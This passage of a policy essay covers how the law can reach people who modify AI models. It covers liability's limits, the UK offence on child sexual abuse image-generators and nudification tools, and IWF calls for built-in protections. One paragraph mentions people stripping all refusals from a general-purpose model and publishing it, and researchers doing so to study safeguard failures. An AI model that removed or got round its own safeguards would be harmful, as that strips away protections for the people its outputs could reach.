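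Liability covers risks that no regulator has thought of, and it costs nothing to a modifier whose model harms nobody. But it works only after someone has been hurt. Williams and colleagues also point out that claimants often can't find out how a model works, and that case law develops slowly. Liability does little about a catastrophe whose damages no modifier could afford to pay. It seems better suited to supporting record-keeping and testing than to replacing them.

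### Bans on models made for a crime

Criminal law can deal with some of the malicious modifiers who would ignore a duty to notify. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The term covers programs, electronic files and services made or adapted to create such images or help create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

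The images were already illegal in the UK, but the fine-tuned models were not. The new offence has no compute threshold and applies to hobbyists as well as businesses, including British citizens and companies that act abroad. Someone who had a model has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. An internet company that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A model hub would therefore have to act on reports but not inspect every upload.

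This offence doesn't appear to be in force yet. The official text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026, with no start date. A separate offence in the same Act covers tools that create fake intimate images, or nudification tools. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a law firm's summary, lists offences on intimate images and image generators among the changes already in force. The image generator offence is probably the one on nudification tools, for which the Home Office published police guidance in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The EU's new ban on similar AI systems took effect on 2 December.

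Such bans work best when the purpose is obvious from the change itself. A person who trains an image model on abuse images can hardly claim an innocent aim. The government says the child abuse offence will not criminalise ordinary AI developers, because it applies to people who adapt models specifically for abuse. For the same reason, the offence wouldn't cover someone who removes all of a general-purpose model's refusals and publishes the result "for research", even if criminals then use it. Lawmakers could ban that too, but researchers also remove refusals to study how safeguards fail, so a ban would need careful exceptions.

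A ban also does not require a careless modifier to find out what its model can do. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* makes a similar point about original developers, arguing that the UK has permitted testing but not required it. The charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a later IWF statement. It wants developers to build in protections from the start and to keep known abuse images out of their training data. Those measures would make a model harder to misuse, even for someone who has downloaded the weights and does not intend to obey the law.
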